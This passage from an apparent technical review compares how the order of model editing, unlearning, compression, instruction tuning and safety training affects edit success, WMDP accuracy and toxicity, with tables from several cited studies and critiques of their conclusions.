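The full definitions add up results over a range of settings, such as compression levels, but the published tables mostly use one setting per method, 4 bits for quantization and 25% of weights removed for pruning. Neither measure subtracts the errors an update makes on its own. On reworded questions, LoRA edits succeeded only 71% of the time without compression, an error of 0.29. The order-free error with AWQ was lower, at 0.26, so none of it is evidence of a conflict.

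### Factual edits and compression

The team edited 50 facts at a time using zsRE, a set of questions and answers, and averaged the results over ten batches. Edit success measures how closely the model's answer matches the new answer, word for word.

| Compression | Order | Fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit only | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Edit first | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
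| | Compress first | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Edit first | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| | Compress first | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| SparseGPT, 25% | Edit first | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Compress first | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Wanda, 25% | Edit first | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| | Compress first | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GPTQ did the most damage, and fine-tuning and LoRA edits held up better when applied before it. With AWQ, the same edits held up slightly better when applied after quantization. Order sensitivity for fine-tuning edits was 0.36 with GPTQ and 0.04 with AWQ, although both methods store weights in 4 bits.

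All 24 models that were both edited and compressed scored between 57% and 60% on MMLU. A developer who checked only this general test would see almost no difference between a model that had kept all its edits and one that had lost four fifths of them.

Most compressed models have to be decompressed before an editor can change them, so in the compress-first experiments Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again after editing. The edit is therefore compressed in both orders, and in the compress-first order the model is compressed twice. This could explain why compressing first failed to protect edits from GPTQ, but it does not explain AWQ's good results.

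Order matters much more when compression is stronger, so low order sensitivity at a mild setting is weak evidence about harsher ones. LoRA edits had a success score of 0.46 when 3-bit AWQ came after editing and 1.00 when it came before. Fine-tuning edits scored 0.33 when SparseGPT removed 55% of the weights after editing and 0.95 when it did so before.

One of the paper's main examples looks doubtful. MEMIT edits had an order sensitivity of 0.24 with Wanda, because their success fell to 0.70 when Wanda removed 25% of the weights afterwards. But success was higher when Wanda removed more weights (0.85 at 35% and 0.75 at 45%), and at those two levels the order made a difference of at most 0.03. Order sensitivity was also close to zero in other models, at 0.00 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.01 in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. The low score at 25% may be a quirk of that run.

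### Unlearning with compression and edits

The team measured unlearning by accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, where lower is better. Llama-3-8B started at 58%, and random guessing gives 25%. The table shows accuracy after two of the unlearning methods.

| Compression | RMU first | RMU second | Gradient difference first | Gradient difference second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – | 26% | – |
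| GPTQ, 4-bit | 27% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 29% | 27% | 24% | 24% |
| SparseGPT, 25% | 28% | 31% | 27% | 50% |
| Wanda, 25% | 29% | 32% | 35% | 52% |

Unlearning usually worked better before compression, and AWQ was again the exception. RMU may fail on a compressed model partly because it is sensitive to its settings. The paper lists one chosen setting per method, so searching for new settings on the compressed model might improve the results.

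Low WMDP scores after compression and unlearning need to be compared with scores after compression alone. Removing 55% of the weights with Wanda lowered accuracy to 36% without any unlearning. Accuracy was still 36% when RMU was added, so the combined result is no evidence that RMU worked. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar problem in Llama-2-7B, where unlearning by gradient ascent seemed to survive 4-bit quantization only because the model had lost nearly all its general ability.

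The general rule also doesn't account for losses in the model's other abilities. Gradient difference followed by 4-bit GPTQ reduced WMDP accuracy to 24%, but MMLU accuracy was only 32%. Applying GPTQ first produced a clearly better model, with 27% on WMDP and 56% on MMLU.

Factual edits and RMU interfered little with each other. Edit success stayed at 0.96 or higher for all three editors in either order, and WMDP accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. With gradient difference, edit success was at least 0.93 when the edits came second but fell to between 0.32 and 0.53 when they came first. Gradient ascent erased every earlier edit and removed little of the hazardous knowledge, leaving WMDP accuracy at 46%.

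Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that editing does not disturb unlearning except when the unlearning method is gradient ascent, but their detailed results contain another large exception. After unlearning with gradient difference, editing 50 unrelated facts with LoRA raised WMDP accuracy from 26% to 54%, close to the original 58%. The edits had restored most of what the model appeared to have forgotten. After unlearning with RMU, the same LoRA edits left accuracy at 29%.

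RMU and MEMIT combine well even when they change the same layers. In the main experiment, RMU changed layer 3 and MEMIT changed layers 4 to 8. When the team made the layers overlap, order sensitivity stayed at or below 0.01 on edit success, rewording and WMDP. The team attributes this to the precision of both methods, each of which mainly affects its own target. The result weakens the case for reserving separate layers for detoxification and facts.

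### Three updates in a row

The appendix reports results for Wanda, RMU and MEMIT applied to one model in all six possible orders. The percentages below are for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Order | Base: edit success | Base: WMDP | Instruct: edit success | Instruct: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 99.2% | 30.8% | 86.7% | 31.5% |
| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 95.9% | 31.3% | 99.1% | 34.7% |
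| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 99.5% | 27.6% | 94.6% | 27.0% |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 99.5% | 28.0% | 91.5% | 27.4% |
| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 26.4% |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 94.7% | 28.2% | 74.8% | 26.3% |

A third update did not ruin the model, as MMLU accuracy stayed between 54% and 59%. The table gives little support for Kolbeinsson and colleagues' advice to compress early, unlearn next and edit last. In both models, more edits survived when editing came first than when it came last, and unlearning worked worst in the two orders that began with compression. The recommended order has the highest MMLU score for the base model, at 56.4%, but the researchers distrust MMLU for this purpose.

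Results from the base model also give more reason to doubt the earlier Wanda result. MEMIT followed by Wanda had scored about 70%, but the same sequence with RMU added at the end scored 99.5%, even though RMU has no obvious way to repair lost facts.

### Which findings could apply to detoxification

None of these experiments included detoxification, so applying their findings to it requires inference. The warning about MMLU is the finding most likely to carry over, because a general knowledge test does not measure how a model writes about people. Kadadekar found the same weakness in tests of text quality.

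Compression could also weaken detoxification by a small edit such as DINM's, much as it weakened the fine-tuning edits. However, low toxicity can probably tolerate more rounding error than edit success, because it only requires the model to avoid a broad range of words, while edit success requires particular words and a single wrong token can spoil an answer.

LoRA's effect on gradient difference is more concerning. Hawkins and colleagues saw toxicity return similarly after fine-tuning chat models on harmless instructions. RMU's compatibility with factual edits is less encouraging than it looks, because RMU reduced toxicity only weakly in the studies by Kadhe, Sepahvand and their colleagues.

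Detoxifying last has its own drawback if it involves fine-tuning, which can remove earlier factual edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning edited versions of GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 usually removed some of the corrected facts. In a few cases, edit success rose instead. For example, full fine-tuning on unrelated questions raised it by 3.4 percentage points in GPT-2 XL with 1,000 MEMIT edits. The study fine-tuned on common-sense questions, so the loss could differ with non-toxic text.

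### Pruning before or after instruction tuning

Xu and colleagues, whose study of compressed Llama-2 and Tülu-2 models was described earlier, ran the most relevant test that measures toxicity. They removed half the weights of Llama-2-7B either before or after training it on the Tülu-2 instructions. When they pruned first, the training adjusted only the remaining weights. They tested quantization only after training, because the methods they used do not allow ordinary fine-tuning afterwards.

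The "4:8" methods keep four weights in every group of eight, a pattern that some hardware can run faster. The other methods can remove weights anywhere. Toxicity is the share of toxic continuations of ToxiGen prompts. A classifier scored the answers to TruthfulQA.

| Pruning method | Toxic, tuned first | Toxic, pruned first | TruthfulQA, tuned first | TruthfulQA, pruned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
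| None (tuned only) | 0.10% | – | 57.7 | – |
| Magnitude | 0.27% | 0.10% | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| Magnitude, 4:8 | 0.12% | 0.08% | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| SparseGPT | 0.07% | 0.05% | 57.5 | 36.5 |
| SparseGPT, 4:8 | 0.31% | 0.08% | 36.7 | 42.0 |
| Wanda | 0.05% | 0.07% | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Wanda, 4:8 | 0.17% | 0.05% | 48.8 | 35.5 |
| GBLM | 0.37% | 0.07% | 37.9 | 35.9 |
| GBLM, 4:8 | 0.75% | 0.08% | 29.7 | 42.0 |

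Pruning first gave less toxic text in seven of the eight comparisons. The order sensitivity of toxicity was largest for GBLM 4:8, at 0.67 percentage points, or 0.0067 on the formula's 0-to-1 scale. With unrestricted SparseGPT, pruning first gave toxicity only 0.02 points lower than tuning first, and it scored 21 points lower on TruthfulQA, which measures how well a model avoids misconceptions.

The toxicity rates are very low. With about 6,000 prompts, GBLM 4:8 produced roughly 45 toxic continuations (0.75%) when tuning came first and 5 when pruning came first. That gap is too large to be sampling chance, though another training run might give a different gap. For unrestricted SparseGPT, the difference is about one continuation, too small to show an effect of order. Even 0.75% is low for prompts designed to provoke hatred, so pruning after tuning weakened the effect of tuning but did not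 come close to removing it.

General damage to the model may explain part of the pattern. On MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions, every model did better when pruning came before tuning. The GBLM 4:8 model scored 5.25 in that order and 2.18 in the reverse order, compared with 5.93 for the unpruned model. Tuning can repair the damage from pruning only if it comes afterward. A model that has partly stopped following instructions may instead continue a hateful prompt.

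However, Xu and colleagues also found that the models pruned first were generally more biased when a question made them choose between social groups. They suspect that instruction tuning increases this bias, so applying it last would leave more of the increase in place.

Lower toxicity is only a side effect of instruction tuning, so order might affect dedicated detoxification differently, especially if the detoxification edits only a few weights and cannot repair the rest of the network. No developer appears to have published a test that detoxifies and updates a released model in both orders. This experiment comes close because its unpruned model is a reproduction of the released Tülu-2-7B.

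### Safety training and unlearning in both orders

In a later study, *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added safety training to the kinds of update tested, with 144 ordered pairs of safety, privacy and fairness updates on six chat models. For safety, they used DPO and CAT, which trains a model to stay safe despite small changes to its input. For privacy, they first taught the models facts about fictional authors, then used the unlearning methods NPO and RMU to remove those facts. For fairness, they used two methods that reduce stereotyping.

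They measured how much of the first update's benefit the second one reversed. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the risk scores at the start, after the first update and after the second, then

relative regression = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁).

A relative regression of 1 means that the second update removed all of the safety benefit of the first, and a negative value means that it made the model safer still. For example, after DPO, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful responses to 46.7% of the safety prompts. Unlearning with NPO then raised this to 51.0%, a relative regression of 0.23. DPO must therefore have lowered the rate by about 19 points, from roughly 65%.

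| Order | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU | 0.31 | −0.32 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| DPO, then NPO | 0.23 | −0.68 | 0.70 | −0.31 | −0.48 | −0.06 |
| RMU, then DPO | −0.06 | −0.26 | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| NPO, then DPO | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 |

Unlearning applied after safety training reversed up to 70% of the safety benefit in some models and added to it in others. Safety training hardly ever restored unlearned content, and it reversed at most about 5% of the unlearning in any of the 24 tests where it came second, including those with CAT. These results favour unlearning first, but the comparison is incomplete because the top two rows show only how much safety survived and the bottom two only how much forgetting survived. To choose an order, a developer also needs to know how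 safe the final model is when safety training comes last.

In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second update achieved its own aim while weakening the first. The most consistent conflict was between fairness and CAT. In all 12 tests, CAT reversed 19% to 72% of the earlier reduction in stereotyping. MMLU scores mostly stayed close to their original values. The team trained each pair only once, so small regressions could disappear in another run.

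These results are closer to detoxification than the WMDP tests are, but they concern harmful responses rather than rude wording. The 404 safety prompts came from two categories, malicious use and "Representation & Toxicity", and a language model judged how harmful each answer was.

To look for a cause, Meng and colleagues measured how far each update moved the model's activations along a direction linked to the first risk. If a is the shift from the first update and b the shift from the second, their compatibility score is

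Σ ab / Σ a²,

summed over test examples and layers. If the first update moves an activation by −2 and the second moves it back by 1, the score is −2/4, or −0.5. The score was negative in all eight selected cases where protection weakened and positive in the three where it did not. With RMU after DPO in Llama-3.2-1B it was −1.69, and with the order reversed it was 0.39.

The score's sign matched the outcome, but its size did not match how much of the first update was reversed. NPO after DPO in Gemma-2-2B scored only −0.05 but reversed 70% of the safety gain. CAT after NPO in Qwen2.5-7B scored −1.32 but reversed less than 5% of the unlearning. The team chose these 11 cases after seeing the results, so the score needs testing on new pairs before anyone uses it to predict conflicts.

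One remedy is to penalize the second update whenever it moves activations back along the first update's direction. In the six conflicts tested, this penalty reduced relative regression to zero or below. When NPO followed DPO in Gemma-2-2B, relative regression fell from 0.70 to 0.00, and NPO kept 97% of its benefit. A developer could try the same penalty when editing or unlearning in a detoxified model, using toxic and non-toxic text to find the detoxification direction.

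### Choosing an order or avoiding the choice

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, propose that, as a general rule, compression should make the milder change first and the stronger one last. They define the advantage of one order as its final performance minus the other's, and predict that this advantage grows with the gap between the two methods' effects.

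One test combined 5% pruning by SparseGPT with quantization by QuaRot. At 8 bits, where both changes are mild, the order altered perplexity by 0.001. At 4 bits, where quantization is the much stronger change, pruning first gave a perplexity about 50 points lower than quantizing first. Order made no difference when another method removed whole sublayers and quantization used 6 bits or more, because that method removed the same sublayers whether or not they had already been quantized.

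By this rule, a developer should detoxify gently and then compress hard. That agrees with the GPTQ results for factual edits but conflicts with the evidence that instruction tuning works better after pruning. The conflict probably arises because pruning and quantization mostly add damage, while training can repair it. Kim and colleagues found that LoRA training after quantization recovered some of the lost performance. It may therefore be better to compress first if the detoxification method retrains much of the model, and to detoxify first if the method is a small edit that can't repair damage. No one has tested this directly.

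A good result after the first stage does not show that the stages are in the best order. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning could make a model much stronger but cause it to get worse in the next stage, when it learned from a teacher model. The paper recommends judging each stage partly by how well the next one works. For detoxification, that would mean comparing methods by the model's toxicity both before and after the planned compression or edit.

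A developer can avoid choosing an order by merging separately trained updates, as SPUNGE does. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) did this with 50 unlearning adapters for Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. Merging them in the original order, in reverse and in a random order gave identical results, as expected, because the calculation uses all the adapters at once. Updates can still conflict even when their order makes no difference. If a detoxification adapter raises a weight by 0.02 and a factual update lowers it by the same amount, adding the two changes cancels both.
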